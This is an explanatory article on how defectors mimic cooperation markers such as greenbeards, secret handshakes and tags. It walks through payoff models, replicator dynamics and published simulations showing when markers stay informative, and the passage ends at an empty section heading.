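# Mimicry of cooperation signals: how defectors copy the markers cooperators use, and what keeps the markers informative

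## What is a cooperation marker, and why would a defector copy one?

A cooperation marker is an observable feature that individuals use to choose whom to help. The best-known example is a hypothetical gene that the biologist Richard Dawkins described in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). It gives its carriers a green beard and makes them help anyone else who has one. Helpers give something up, but the gene can spread because the help goes to its other carriers. A defector who has the beard but doesn't help receives help from bearded strangers without giving anything up, so he ends up better off than any of them.

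A marker can be almost anything that others can observe, such as a protein on the surface of a cell, a gesture, an accent, a ritual or a property of a computer program. A marked cooperator is an individual that shows the marker, helps others who show it and refuses to help the rest. A mimic is a defector that shows the marker, and a false beard is a mimic whose marker is genetic. A world without markers is a useful starting point for explaining why cooperators would rely on them and why mimics do so well.

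### Cooperation among strangers

The usual model is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players meet once and each chooses, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. In its simplest version a cooperator pays a cost c to give the partner a benefit b, with b larger than c. A defector pays nothing and gives nothing. With b = 3 and c = 1, a player's payoffs are:

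| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 2 | −1 |
| **Player defects** | 3 | 0 |

A player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the partner does, because a defector gives up nothing to help. But two defectors get nothing, while two cooperators get 2 each.

In a large population where partners meet at random and a share x cooperates, a cooperator earns 3x − 1 on average and a defector earns 3x. If nine in ten cooperate, those averages are 1.7 and 2.7. The gap is c at every value of x, so defectors earn more however common cooperation is.

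In replicator dynamics, a model of how populations change, a strategy's share of the population grows when it earns more than the average. With two strategies, the cooperators' share, x, changes at a rate of x(1 − x) times the difference between the two payoffs, which here comes to −cx(1 − x). This rate is negative whenever both types are present, so cooperators dwindle from any starting mix, and the average payoff, 2x, falls with them. The equation is the same whether growth stands for offspring or for people imitating whoever is doing well. Dawkins called this kind of process "subversion from within". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism*, biologists from the 1960s on saw it as the major weakness of the idea that altruism evolves because it is good for groups. Free-riders in a group of altruists still do better than the altruists, even though the group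 may well do better than other groups.

The slide ends at universal defection, which is evolutionarily stable. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if no rare alternative can invade once nearly everyone plays it. A rare newcomer meets the common strategy almost every time, so it fails if it earns less in those meetings than the common strategy earns against itself. If the two earn the same, the common strategy must earn more against the newcomer than the newcomer earns against its own kind. Universal defection meets the first condition, since a lone cooperator gets −1 where everyone else gets 0. Universal cooperation, by contrast, is not stable, since a lone defector gets 3 where everyone else gets 2.

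### Getting the help to the right partners

All of this depends on random matching. Suppose instead that everyone meets their own type with probability r, and a random member of the population otherwise. A cooperator's chance of getting a cooperative partner is then r + (1 − r)x, and a defector's is (1 − r)x. The difference is r, whatever x is. Cooperators still lose c every time, but they receive b more often than defectors, and their average payoff is higher when rb > c. With b = 3 and c = 1, r has to exceed one third.

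Here r measures assortment, or how much more often than chance cooperators' help reaches other cooperators. Biologists call the inequality Hamilton's rule and read r as relatedness, because W. D. Hamilton first worked it out for families. In *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II* (1964), he wrote that for an altruistic trait to spread, the relative must gain more than 1/r units of reproductive success for every unit the altruist loses. Full siblings have an r of one half, so the relative must gain more than two units. Cousins have an r of one eighth, which raises the threshold to eight.

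Under the rule as stated in *The green beards of language* (2013), the helper's loss must be smaller than the recipient's gain multiplied by the chance that the recipient carries the same gene for cooperation. This is a good approximation as long as the gene is rare. In *Greenbeards*, Gardner and West (2010) define relatedness more exactly, as a statistical measure of how similar two individuals are compared with the population average. If 80% of the population carries the gene, a partner with an 80% chance of carrying it has a relatedness of zero, and a partner with a lower chance has a negative relatedness.

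On this reading, the rule doesn't depend on ancestry. Two individuals usually share a gene because they have a common parent, but the rule also applies if they share it for any other reason, even if they differ everywhere else in their genomes. Ågren and Clark (2018) explain in *Selfish genetic elements* that the relatedness that matters is at the spot in the genome that underlies the social behaviour. So an altruist might not need relatives at all if it could find strangers who carried the gene.

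### From a supergene to a green beard

Hamilton arrived at this possibility by considering nestlings. Chicks in a tree nest can't mix with other broods, so a chick is equally related to all its nestmates and can't use relatedness to choose between them. But some nestmates carry the gene for helping and some don't, and a chick that could tell them apart would gain by it. With full siblings, a rare gene and the payoffs above, helping every nestmate alike is worth ½ × 3 − 1 = 0.5 per encounter to the gene. Helping only the carriers is worth ½ × (3 − 1) = 1, because the chick no longer loses 1 each time it meets a nestmate without the gene.

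For this to work, he wrote, one would need at the simplest a "supergene" (in effect a cluster of genes that parents pass on together) that affects a perceptible feature of the organism, the perception of that feature in others, and the social response to it. He admitted that this might sound improbable, but argued that the same objections apply to assortative mating, the pairing of like with like, which has clearly evolved, probably many times. If similar individuals could also find each other to cooperate, altruism could extend far beyond what family ties allow.

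A greenbeard is a gene, or a tightly linked set of genes, that gives its carriers a marker, lets them recognise the marker in others, and makes them help those who have it. The name comes from Dawkins, who used a green beard as his example of such a marker in 1976.

Suppose a share p of a well-mixed population carries such a gene. A carrier loses c only when it meets another carrier, so its average loss is pc. The benefit it gives averages pb and goes only to other carriers, so r = 1. Gardner and West put these terms into Hamilton's rule and get a net effect of p(b − c), which is positive whenever b exceeds c. At a frequency of 1%, with b = 3 and c = 1, the advantage is only 0.02 per encounter, but it grows as the gene spreads.

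David Queller argued in 1984 that Hamilton's rule doesn't cover this case, because the average relatedness between partners in a fully mixed population is zero, and the rule then seems to forbid any altruism. Gardner and West answer that he averaged over the wrong individuals. The rule uses the relatedness between the helper and those who actually receive the help, and a greenbeard's help goes only to other carriers. The marker creates this relatedness, as family ties do in the ordinary case.

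A secret handshake is closely related to a greenbeard, but it needn't be genetic. It is a signal new to the population that lets a few cooperators recognise one another among defectors. Two handshakers who meet earn 2 each. With everyone else they defect and earn 0, the same as the defectors around them. Universal defection is stable against an ordinary cooperator but not against a handshaker. The two strategies tie at the first step of the stability test, which compares their payoffs against defectors, and defection loses at the second, which compares their payoffs against handshakers. The signal's newness matters a great deal because no defector gives it yet.

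### Keeping the beard and dropping the help

Hamilton had already warned that changes in behaviour that serve individual advantage are "liable to disrupt any ad hoc system of discrimination". He was discussing how animals tell close relatives from distant ones, but the remark fits the greenbeard even better. Gardner and West trace the specific objection to two works from 1976, the book in which Dawkins named the greenbeard and a paper by the biologist John Maynard Smith.

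In a population made up entirely of marked cooperators, everyone earns 2 per encounter. Suppose a mutation, or the reshuffling of genes in sexual reproduction, produces one individual that has the beard but does not help. It earns 3. As its descendants spread, they start to meet each other and earn 0 in those meetings, but a marked cooperator who meets one of them earns −1. A false beard therefore always earns 1 more than a marked cooperator would against the same partner. Gardner and West find that selection favours the false beard at every frequency, and *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality* (2021) concludes that altruism based on green beards should not last long in evolutionary time.

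Kin recognition is less vulnerable to this. Animals that help whoever smells like them also rely on a marker, but animals that smell alike usually share a parent, which makes them similar across the whole genome, including at whatever genes govern helping. Two bearded strangers share only the beard gene and its close neighbours. Once some animals have the beard but don't help, the beard is no longer evidence that its bearer will help. For this reason, biologists long treated greenbeards as a thought experiment, though they have since found several real ones, mostly in microbes.

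The marker and the disposition to help don't have to go together as tightly as most people assumed, at least for altruism to start spreading. In the model in *Green beards in the light of indirect genetic effects* (Trubenová and Hager, 2019), individuals vary in how strong a marker they carry and how disposed they are to help, and they help more when their companions are more strongly marked. Groups form at random, so kinship plays no role. The disposition to help increases if its genetic correlation with the marker exceeds a threshold, which falls as groups get larger, as help becomes more valuable relative to its cost, and as individuals respond more strongly to the marker. In groups of 15, with cost and benefit of equal strength and equal genetic variation in the two traits, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.07 if one unit of marker in a companion prompts one unit of extra help,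 and about 0.71 if it prompts only a tenth of a unit.

However, individuals in this model help everyone in their group equally, so a weakly marked member gets as much from a given helper as a strongly marked one, unlike in Dawkins's picture. A high initial correlation between marker strength and disposition to help also gave no lasting protection against cheaters. Trubenová and Hager let populations evolve for 500 generations and then added a single cheater with a strong marker and a weak disposition to help. The cheater's type took over about as often whether the initial correlation had been 0, 0.45 or 0.9.

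### When a marker carries information

The objection applies beyond genes. Gardner and West also raise it against several explanations of human cooperation which suppose that cooperators differ visibly from cheats, for instance by smiling and laughing more. They argue that unless something ties smiling to helping, people who smile and cheat will do best.

Biologists distinguish signals from cues. A signal is a feature that evolved because it changes the behaviour of those who perceive it, to the sender's benefit. A cue is informative to those who perceive it but didn't evolve to influence them. An alert bird's call that makes a stalking predator give up is a signal, while the rustle a predator hears as a bird looks for food is a cue. Markers of cooperation can be either. Suppose helpers in some species happen to smell of the food they share. While no one acts on the smell, a defector gains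 nothing by having it, and the smell stays a good guide to who shares. Once helpers begin to choose partners by smell, a defector with the smell gains b each time the smell wins it help. A cue can thus be reliable partly because no one has been using it, so a strong correlation between a feature and cooperation doesn't by itself show that the feature would stay reliable once helpers chose partners by it.

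An imperfect marker is still informative if cooperators show it more often than defectors do. If 90% of cooperators and 10% of defectors have the marker, seeing it multiplies the odds that its bearer cooperates by nine. Defectors can destroy that information by acquiring the marker. When 90% of them have it too, seeing it doesn't change the odds, and cooperators who still trust it end up helping defectors who don't help them in return.

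The information also disappears if everyone comes to share the marker, even without cheating. Selection favours a helping greenbeard at every frequency, so if no false beard appears, the gene spreads until the whole population carries it. Gardner and West point out that the helping then looks indiscriminate, because the carriers have nobody left to refuse. Nobody is exploited, and everyone earns b − c. An unbearded newcomer would still stand out, but a defector born inside the population would not, because it inherits the beard and doesn't have to copy it.

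## How does a secret handshake spread, and how do mimics end it?

In a game with more than one stable outcome, a population can get stuck in one that is worse for everyone than another, because nobody gains by changing alone. In *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990), the economist Arthur Robson described how a mutant with a secret handshake can break any such outcome. The mutant gives a new signal, which doesn't lower its payoff, and checks whether each partner gives it too. If the partner does, the mutant plays the action that leads to the better outcome. Otherwise, it plays the old action and does exactly as well as its partner.

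### Why the handshake lasts in some games and not in others

Robson's simplest example is a coordination game. Two players earn 2 each if both follow a new convention, 1 each if both keep to the old one, and nothing if they choose differently. In a population that keeps to the old convention, a player who switches earns 0 instead of 1. Handshakers avoid this loss by following the new convention only with each other. If they make up a share s of the population, they earn 1 with the incumbents and 2 with each other, which averages 1 + s. The incumbents earn 1, so the handshake spreads from any starting share.

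Mimicry is a disadvantage in this game because a player who gives the signal but keeps to the old convention fails to match the handshakers and earns nothing from them. While mimics are rare, they average 1 − s, less than anyone else. Once everyone has moved to the new convention, it is stable in its own right, since a player who goes back to the old one earns 0 instead of 2.

Later economists studied coordination games in which each player's preferences are private and the players talk before they choose. *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values* (2020) examines equilibria that players would not abandon after further talk. In these equilibria, players always coordinate, and they reach the outcome both prefer whenever there is one. The equilibria are also evolutionarily stable.

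In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, handshakers cannot lead the population to a better stable outcome, because none exists. They still do well at first, but mimics can then exploit them. Robson concluded that players can reach mutual cooperation in this game "temporarily but not permanently".

He was more hopeful about the repeated game, where his argument seemed to make the eventual evolution of cooperation inevitable. Repetition limits what a mimic can gain. Suppose two handshakers cooperate in the first round and then copy each other's last move, and they happen to play ten rounds without knowing which will be the last. With b = 3 and c = 1, each earns 20. A mimic who always defects against a handshaker earns 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards. Mutual cooperation can therefore be stable in the repeated game, and the handshake helps a population reach it, much as in the coordination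 game.

*The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour, 2026) reports the same contrast between games in a simulation of 1,800 agents, who choose among 100 signals that each have their own cost. Every agent inherits a tendency to send certain signals and a rule for which signals to answer with cooperation. In the Stag Hunt, a game in which a player gains less by exploiting a cooperator than by cooperating with one, nearly everyone ends up cooperating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, signals that win cooperation attract exploiters and lose their effect. Cooperation survives, but in the typical encounter one player cooperates and the other defects.

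Abolhasani and colleagues also tried to reproduce these results with simplified equations that treat signals and responses as statistically independent. The equations reproduce cooperation in the Stag Hunt but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperation depends on correlations between signals and responses. These correlations arise partly because signals are rare and offspring inherit the signal and the response together. The few agents who send a rare signal therefore tend to respond to it in the same way, as handshakers do when they first appear.

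### Three types in one population

The rise and fall of a handshake takes only three types to model. Let x be the share of marked cooperators and y the share of mimics. The rest are plain defectors, who neither signal nor help. Giving the signal costs k in every encounter, whoever the partner is. The payoffs to the player on the left are:

| | Meets a marked cooperator | Meets a mimic | Meets a plain defector |
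|---|---|---|---|
| **Marked cooperator** | b − c − k | −c − k | −k |
| **Mimic** | b − k | −k | −k |
| **Plain defector** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If everyone meets at random, multiplying each payoff by the chance of that meeting gives the averages:

- Marked cooperators earn x(b − c) − yc − k.
- Mimics earn xb − k.
- Plain defectors earn 0.

Subtracting the first average from the second gives the mimics' advantage:

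(xb − k) − (x(b − c) − yc − k) = xc + yc = c(x + y)

Marked cooperators and mimics lose the same amount by signaling, so that loss cancels when their payoffs are compared. They differ only in that marked cooperators help partners who signal and mimics do not. Helping reduces a marked cooperator's payoff by c, and its partner signals with probability x + y. Mimics therefore do better at every frequency, by an average of c(x + y). With c = 1, their advantage is 0.05 when one player in twenty signals and 1 when everyone does, so mimics displace marked cooperators faster as the handshake spreads.

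Marked cooperators and mimics do better than plain defectors only when there are enough marked cooperators for the gains from meeting them to exceed the loss from signalling. Suppose b = 3, c = 1 and k = 0.1. If there are no mimics, marked cooperators earn 2x − 0.1, which is positive when x is above 0.05. Mimics earn 3x − 0.1, which is positive when x is above about 0.033. In general, the thresholds are k/(b − c) for marked cooperators and k/b for mimics. The mimics' threshold is always lower, so whenever marked cooperators are common enough to benefit from the handshake, mimics benefit from it too.

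Mimics make it harder for the handshake to spread. Marked cooperators do better than plain defectors only when x exceeds 0.05 + y/2. If a tenth of the population are mimics (y = 0.1), the threshold doubles from 0.05 to 0.10.

### Once round the cycle

In a population of plain defectors, a lone handshaker has nobody to cooperate with, so its payoff is −0.1, the amount that signalling subtracts. In a population of 100, handshakers do better than defectors only once there are six of them. Each then has five chances in 99 of meeting another, which adds just over 0.1 to its expected payoff, just enough to offset the loss from signalling. Selection works against any smaller number, so at least six have to arrive together or a few have to multiply by luck. If luck alone decided who imitated whom, a single handshaker's descendants would reach six before dying out one time in six. The loss from signalling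 makes that somewhat less likely. If signalling subtracts nothing, as in Robson's version, a lone handshaker does as well as everyone else and two do better.

Past the threshold, handshakers spread faster as they find more partners. Their average payoff is 0.9 when they are half the population and 1.9 when they are all of it. The plain defectors still earn 0, so they disappear.

A single mimic in this population earns 2.9 and, unlike the first handshaker, doesn't need others of its type to succeed. In replicator dynamics, a payoff advantage of 1 multiplies the ratio of the higher-earning type to the other by e, about 2.7, per unit of time. With everyone signalling, mimics go from 1% to 99% of the population in about nine units. As their share rises, marked cooperators waste more help on them. By the time marked cooperators fall to about 37% of the population, they earn less than a plain defector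 would.

The cooperators keep declining until the mimics have almost none left to exploit. Once x drops below about 0.033, mimics earn less than plain defectors, because the occasional payoff of 3 no longer makes up for the 0.1 they lose in every encounter. Plain defectors then replace the mimics slowly, because their advantage is at most 0.1. They take about ninety units of time to go from 1% to 99% of the population, ten times as long as the mimics' rise.

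The population is then back where it started, and in the equations it stays there, because the ratio of mimics to marked cooperators never falls and no stable mix of the three types exists. Only mutation or luck can bring handshakers above the threshold again. The new handshakers may use a different signal, which the remaining mimics don't give.

In this model, the signal cost k makes it harder for a handshake to get started, but it also removes the mimics once the cooperators have gone. If k is zero, mimics and plain defectors earn the same at that stage, and only chance can remove the mimics. The cost doesn't make the signal honest, though, since it is the same for cooperators and mimics.

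The outcome is different if the signal reduces only the mimics' payoff. Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Costly hide and seek pays*, studied a model of this kind, in which conditional cooperators need no disguise and defectors give up some payoff to look like them. A lone cooperator among plain defectors loses nothing, provided it always recognises them. If mimicry reduces a defector's payoff by 0.1 and the other payoffs are as before, the three types have equal payoffs when 3.3% of the population are cooperators, 6.7% are mimics and 90% are plain defectors. This balance is unstable in replicator dynamics, and after any small disturbance the three shares swing more and more widely. But here cooperators can return without first reaching a threshold.

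In all these models, mimicry benefits defectors only because cooperators are selective. In *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, McNally and Jackson (2013) connect conditional cooperation with the evolution of deceit more generally, using evidence from a comparison of primates.

### How much of the time does the population cooperate?

If handshakes keep appearing and mimics keep ending them, the population alternates between cooperation and defection. Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999), in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, asked how much of the time it cooperates. In their model, players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can send a costly signal before each round. Handshakers cooperate if their partner sends the same signal and defect otherwise. Because they ignore what the partner did in earlier rounds, mimics escape the retaliation that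 protects cooperation in the ten-round example above.

Mutation produces the first handshakers, then the mimics who displace them, and later new groups of handshakers with other signals. Wiseman and Yilankaya found that as the probability of mutation approaches zero, cooperation occurs half the time on average. In the 2001 journal version, they state more cautiously that cooperation occurs "a positive fraction of the time".

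When mutations are very rare, each takeover ends long before the next mutant appears, so the population spends almost all its time either cooperating or defecting. The share of time it cooperates depends on how long a successful mimic takes to appear during cooperation and how long a successful handshake takes to appear during defection. If both take 1,000 rounds on average, the population cooperates half the time. If the handshake takes 3,000 rounds and the mimic 1,000, it cooperates a quarter of the time.

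Cooperation can keep a positive share of the time only if the wait for a handshake doesn't grow without limit relative to the wait for a mimic as mutations get rarer. This is hard when the signal lowers its sender's fitness. In the population of 100 above, a single mutant can end cooperation, but starting it takes six handshakers. If each of the six had to come from a separate mutation at about the same time, making mutations ten times rarer would make the wait for a mimic about ten times longer and the wait for a handshake up to a million times longer. Cooperation would then take up almost none of the time. It keeps a positive share only if one rare event can start a handshake, either because a whole group appears at once or because one mutant's descendants multiply by luck.

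In simulations with mutation rates above zero, Wiseman and Yilankaya found that cooperation can last for long periods. It does better when mutual cooperation has a much higher payoff than mutual defection, and when defecting against a cooperator brings little extra payoff. But in some cases a higher payoff for defecting against a cooperator led to more cooperation, which is surprising because that payoff is what favors mimics.

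### Handshakes among neighbours

So far, everyone has been equally likely to meet everyone else. Handshakers get started much more easily if players interact only with their neighbours. Suppose the three types are on a square grid, where each player meets the four players around it and sometimes copies a neighbour who is doing better. Two adjacent handshakers among plain defectors each gain 2 from the other and lose 0.1 in each of their four encounters, for a total of 1.6. The defectors around them earn 0, so two adjacent handshakers are enough for the handshake to start spreading, however large the population is.

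A mimic beside one of these handshakers does better still, earning 3 − 0.4 = 2.6. But once mimics have replaced the cooperators nearby, each mimic earns −0.4 and plain defectors start to take over. The same cycle runs at different times in different parts of the grid, so cooperators can spread in one area while mimics are wiping them out in another. Theorists use the term cyclic dominance for a loop in which each type displaces one rival and loses to the other.

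On Szolnoki and Perc's grid, this loop appeared as travelling waves. When cooperators recognised plain defectors perfectly, raising the cost of deceit made mimics more common up to a point. The higher cost hurt plain defectors most, because they live by displacing mimics. Further increases reduced the number of mimics only after plain defectors had died out. When the cost exceeded about 0.4 times the gain from mutual cooperation, mimics died out too, leaving only cooperators.

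Recent models apply the same reasoning to cheap talk, which is communication that is not binding and does not directly affect payoffs. *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation* (Song, Shen and Han, 2025) studies a game in which players first announce an intention to cooperate or stay silent, and then choose whether to cooperate. Conditional cooperators announce and then help only those who also announced. Mimics announce and defect, plain defectors stay silent and defect, and unconditional cooperators announce and help everyone. The model subtracts a reasoning cost from the payoffs of conditional cooperators and mimics for the extra thought their strategies require. Without the unconditional cooperators, this is the three-type model above, with the reasoning cost in place of k.

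Song and colleagues express both the reasoning cost and the strength of the dilemma, c/(b − c), as fractions of the gain from mutual cooperation, b − c. When players meet at random and strongly prefer to imitate those who earn more, cheap talk fails to sustain cooperation. At a dilemma strength of 0.2, mimics take over if the reasoning cost is zero, and plain defectors take over if it is 0.1. Many cooperators survive only when payoffs have little influence on imitation, so that even poor strategies persist. Song and colleagues note that this fits laboratory experiments with one-shot games, in which talking beforehand raises cooperation only temporarily.

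On a grid of 40,000 players, the outcome depends on the payoff penalty for reasoning. With the dilemma strength still at 0.2, mimics dominate if there is no penalty. At a penalty of 0.1, conditional cooperators, mimics and plain defectors settle at similar shares, each displacing one of the others. From about 0.16, mimicry is no longer viable and a different cycle sustains cooperation. Conditional cooperators displace plain defectors, unconditional cooperators displace conditional ones because they get the same cooperation without the penalty, and plain defectors exploit the unconditional cooperators. Above about 0.27, conditional cooperators also disappear and plain defectors win.

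These results depend partly on which strategies the model includes. A player can make one of two announcements and respond to each announcement from a partner in one of two ways, which gives eight possible strategies. The 2025 model has only four of them. *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* (Song, Ogbo and colleagues, 2026) includes all eight. Defection still prevailed when players met at random, but on the grid cooperation flourished under a wider range of conditions than in the four-strategy model.

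One of the added strategies, "suspicious cooperation", accounted for much of the difference when the dilemma was weak. Suspicious cooperators stay silent, defect against anyone who announces an intention to cooperate, and help anyone who is silent. Silence is in effect their marker, and plain defectors mimic it because they are silent too. In the resulting cycle, plain defectors displace suspicious cooperators and then lose ground to conditional cooperators. Unconditional cooperators then replace the conditional ones, until suspicious cooperators exploit the unconditional ones.

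False announcements still reduced cooperation in stronger dilemmas. At a dilemma strength of 0.2 and a reasoning cost of 0.1, mimics thrived and cooperation was low. Cooperation recovered when the reasoning cost rose to 0.18, which was too high for the mimics, but collapsed when it rose above about 0.25. Cooperation was high only at dilemma strengths up to about 0.3. The example of b = 3 and c = 1 has a strength of 0.5, so even on a grid, cheap talk would not produce widespread cooperation at those payoffs.

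## Can cooperators stay ahead by changing their markers?

In the cycles described so far, mimics end cooperation, and it returns when a few cooperators come up with a signal that the mimics don't give. How much cooperation this can sustain depends on how fast cooperators find new markers and how fast defectors copy the current one. Modellers usually call these markers tags. A tag is arbitrary and takes no effort or resources to show, and offspring inherit it from their parents or learners copy it from someone who is doing well.

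### Tags and tolerance

*Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity* (Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod, 2001) describes the best-known tag model, which simulates 100 agents with no memory or reputations. Each agent has a tag, which is a number between 0 and 1, and a tolerance. In every generation, each agent gets three chances to help a randomly chosen agent, and it helps if the gap between their tags is no larger than its own tolerance. Helping adds 1 to the recipient's score and takes 0.1 from the helper's. The program then compares each agent with another at random and copies the higher scorer into the next generation. Each offspring has a 10% chance of getting a new random tag and a 10% chance of getting a slightly different tolerance.

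Over 30 runs of 30,000 generations, agents helped in 73.6% of encounters. Tolerances started high, so agents initially helped about two thirds of the time. Less tolerant agents did better because they received help from tolerant ones and gave little themselves, and in a typical run the helping rate had fallen to 43% by generation 70. By then, a few small groups happened to have very similar tags. Their members helped one another and multiplied until 75 to 80% of the population had tags within each other's tolerance.

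No cluster of this kind lasts. Nearly all its members have the same tag, so a higher tolerance does them little harm. Random mutation therefore pushes the average tolerance up, from 0.010 when a cluster takes over to 0.027 when it falls. Eventually a mutant appears with a slightly different tag and a very low tolerance. It gets help from most of the cluster but gives almost none. Its descendants inherit the new tag, help each other and replace the old cluster. In the run that Riolo and colleagues plotted, this happened at generations 226 and 356, and each time the rate of helping dropped sharply and then recovered.

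The result depended on the number of chances to help and the cost of helping. With two chances per generation instead of three, the rate was 4.3%, while ten chances raised it only to 79.2%. The rate stayed near 73.5% as the cost of helping rose to 0.3, then fell to 24.7% at a cost of 0.5 and 2.2% at 0.6.

### Agents that could not refuse

The low-tolerance mutant is not quite a mimic, because it still helps any agent whose tag is identical to its own. Tolerance in this model can't fall below zero, and even an agent with zero tolerance helps exact matches. Ten generations after a cluster took over, 97% of its members had exactly the same tag, so most of them had no way to defect against each other. Roberts and Sherratt (2002), in *Does similarity breed cooperation?*, reran the simulation but let tolerance fall slightly below zero, so that agents could refuse to help even those with identical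 tags. The rate of helping fell from 73.6% to 1.48%.

Edmonds and Hales (2003), in *Replication, Replication and Replication*, rebuilt the model from its published description and found that tolerance had almost no effect. When chance settled ties between equal scores, agents helped 73.7% of the time if tolerance could evolve and 75.3% if everyone's tolerance was fixed at zero. Helping disappeared when the gap between two tags had to be strictly smaller than the tolerance, because an agent with zero tolerance then helps nobody. Helping fell to about 4% when offspring copied their parent's tag with slight errors. Edmonds and Hales concluded that the original result holds for "compulsory donation" within groups that can copy their tags exactly, a much narrower claim than the title of the 2001 paper suggests.

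In a published reply, Riolo and colleagues reproduced the collapse but attributed it partly to how often mutation in the altered model produced agents that never help. They wrote that cooperation returned when there were fewer such mutants, though its extent depended on the cost of helping, the number of encounters and other settings. They reported the same after adding a separate trait that switches helping off, but their short reply gave no figures. A later replication with a trait of this kind found very little cooperation. At the original settings, agents helped 1.6% of the time when mutation could switch helping back on. When mutation could only switch it off, helping disappeared, usually within 10 to 20 generations. The 1.6% is the more informative result, because a population that can't regain helping is bound to lose it eventually.

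Both sides agreed that mimics can destroy any one group. "There is no dispute that particular cooperative tag groups are invadable," Riolo and colleagues wrote in their reply. But they argued that cooperation across the whole population could still be substantial if new groups formed quickly enough to replace the ones that defectors ruined. This argument is better than the simulation they first based it on, and later models made it precise.

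### Many beard colours at once

*Altruism through beard chromodynamics* (Jansen and van Baalen, 2006) models a population with many possible beard colours, in which individuals interact mostly with neighbours. One gene sets an individual's colour and another determines whether it helps others of the same colour. A mimic has the same colour as helpers but lacks the gene for helping.

They then varied how closely the genes for colour and helping were coupled. When the two traits always passed to offspring together, the dynamics were highly unstable and altruism died out. When the coupling was loose, many colours coexisted and altruism persisted, even where the population had only weak spatial structure.

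Reshuffling can give helpers a new marker, even though it also lets defectors inherit the beard without the helping, which is the usual objection to greenbeards. Suppose a red helper and a blue defector have offspring that can inherit colour from one parent and behaviour from the other. Some of the offspring will be red defectors, who exploit the red helpers. Others will be blue helpers, and if blue helpers have been rare in the area, few defectors there have prospered by being blue. The blue helpers' own offspring settle nearby and mostly inherit both traits, so they have partners to cooperate with. Under complete coupling, colour and behaviour are always inherited together, so helping cannot move to another colour this way.

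According to *Sympathy and similarity* (Sigmund, 2009), the link between colour and helping must be neither too tight nor too loose. Defectors can fake any colour that becomes too common, so the link must be loose enough for helping to survive by becoming paired with another colour. But if it is too loose, a helper's offspring are no longer much more likely to help than others of their colour, and colour stops being a guide to behaviour.

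### How fast do cooperators have to change?

Traulsen and Nowak (2007), in *Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations*, derived a condition under which cooperators can stay ahead of defectors even when everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. In their model, each individual has one of K tags and is either a cooperator, who helps anyone with the same tag, or a defector, who helps nobody. A defector is a mimic if it has the same tag as the cooperators it meets.

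One run of their simulation had 50 individuals, and the benefit of cooperation was twice its cost. At each step, one individual compared itself with another and possibly copied it. Everyone started as a cooperator with a red tag, but red defectors took over after about 1,200 steps. Cooperation returned under a blue tag at around step 4,500, and blue defectors ended it at around step 6,000.

The condition depends on two mutation rates. Let u be the rate of mutations that change an individual's strategy but keep its tag, and v the rate of those that change both. As in Wiseman and Yilankaya's model, if mutations are rare, the share of time the population spends cooperating depends on how often cooperators replace defectors and vice versa.

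A mutant that does exactly as well as everyone else takes over a population of N with probability 1/N, by luck alone. Payoff differences raise or lower that chance. When selection is weak and the population is large, the changes are proportional to the amounts in this table:

| Takeover | Mutation rate | Change in the mutant's chance | With b = 3, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defectors replace cooperators with the same tag | u | +3c | +3 |
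| Cooperators replace defectors with the same tag | u | −3c | −3 |
| Cooperators replace defectors with a different tag | v | +(b − c) | +2 |
| Defectors replace cooperators with a different tag | v | −2(b − c) | −4 |

Cooperators with a new tag gain less than defectors with the wrong tag lose. Cooperators with a new tag have few partners at first. Established cooperators have many, but they don't help defectors with the wrong tag.

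Multiplying each change by its mutation rate and adding up gives (b − c)v − 3cu for takeovers by cooperators and 3cu − 2(b − c)v for takeovers by defectors. The first is larger when 3(b − c)v exceeds 6cu, which simplifies to

b/c > 1 + 2u/v.

If the two kinds of mutation are equally common, b/c has to exceed 3. The running example of b = 3 and c = 1 is exactly at that threshold, so the population would spend half its time cooperating. If changes of strategy come with a new tag ten times as often as without one, b/c only has to exceed 1.2. If they come with a new tag a tenth as often as without one, it has to exceed 21.

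The number of tags, K, matters because it affects v. Suppose a mutant is equally likely to become any of the other types. It can switch to K − 1 other tags but can keep its old tag in only one way, so v is K − 1 times u, and the condition becomes b/c > (K + 1)/(K − 1). With two tags, b/c must exceed 3; with three, it must exceed 2; and with a hundred, about 1.02. Traulsen and Nowak conclude that, with enough tags, cooperators outnumber defectors on average whenever the benefit of helping exceeds its cost.

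Tag and strategy could plausibly change together in culture. Someone who stopped helping after cooperation failed among people with a red tag might try again with a blue one. This is far less plausible for genes. If separate genes control tag and strategy, both have to mutate at the same moment, which hardly ever happens. Suppose a tag has ten genetic sites with two variants each, and each site mutates once in a thousand births. Even with the resulting 1,024 possible tags, b/c, the ratio of the benefit of helping to its cost, would have to exceed about 200. If half of the sites that determine strategy also affect the tag, the threshold falls back to 3, because a single mutation can then change both traits.

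This explains why Jansen and van Baalen's result depends on individuals interacting with their neighbours. Their model puts tag and strategy on separate genes, and Traulsen and Nowak argue that cooperators would not be expected to dominate a fully mixed population when the two genes are separate.

Meeting the condition means only that the population cooperates more than half the time on average, and when selection is weak the share can be barely above half. The condition also assumes that most tags are free of defectors. If mutation is frequent, or if the population is so large that types take a very long time to die out, every tag always has a few defectors, so a cooperator who switches to a new tag finds mimics already there. In the simulations, higher mutation rates raised the ratio that cooperators needed, but cooperation could still evolve if the benefit was large enough.

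Santos, Pacheco and Skyrms (2011) similarly found in *Co-evolution of pre-play signaling and cooperation* that cooperative strategies did better when more signals were available. In their model, individuals send a signal with no fixed meaning before they play, and both the signals and the responses to them evolve in a finite population. Cooperators could use the variety of signals to predict what a partner would do and avoid defectors.

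In the cheap-talk model with eight strategies from the previous section, two signals help cooperators only a little. The model's conditional and suspicious cooperators in effect use announcement and silence as two tags. Song and colleagues found that when players met at random and no payoff was deducted for reasoning, both kinds of cooperator survived, but only in small numbers.

### Tags that change in small steps

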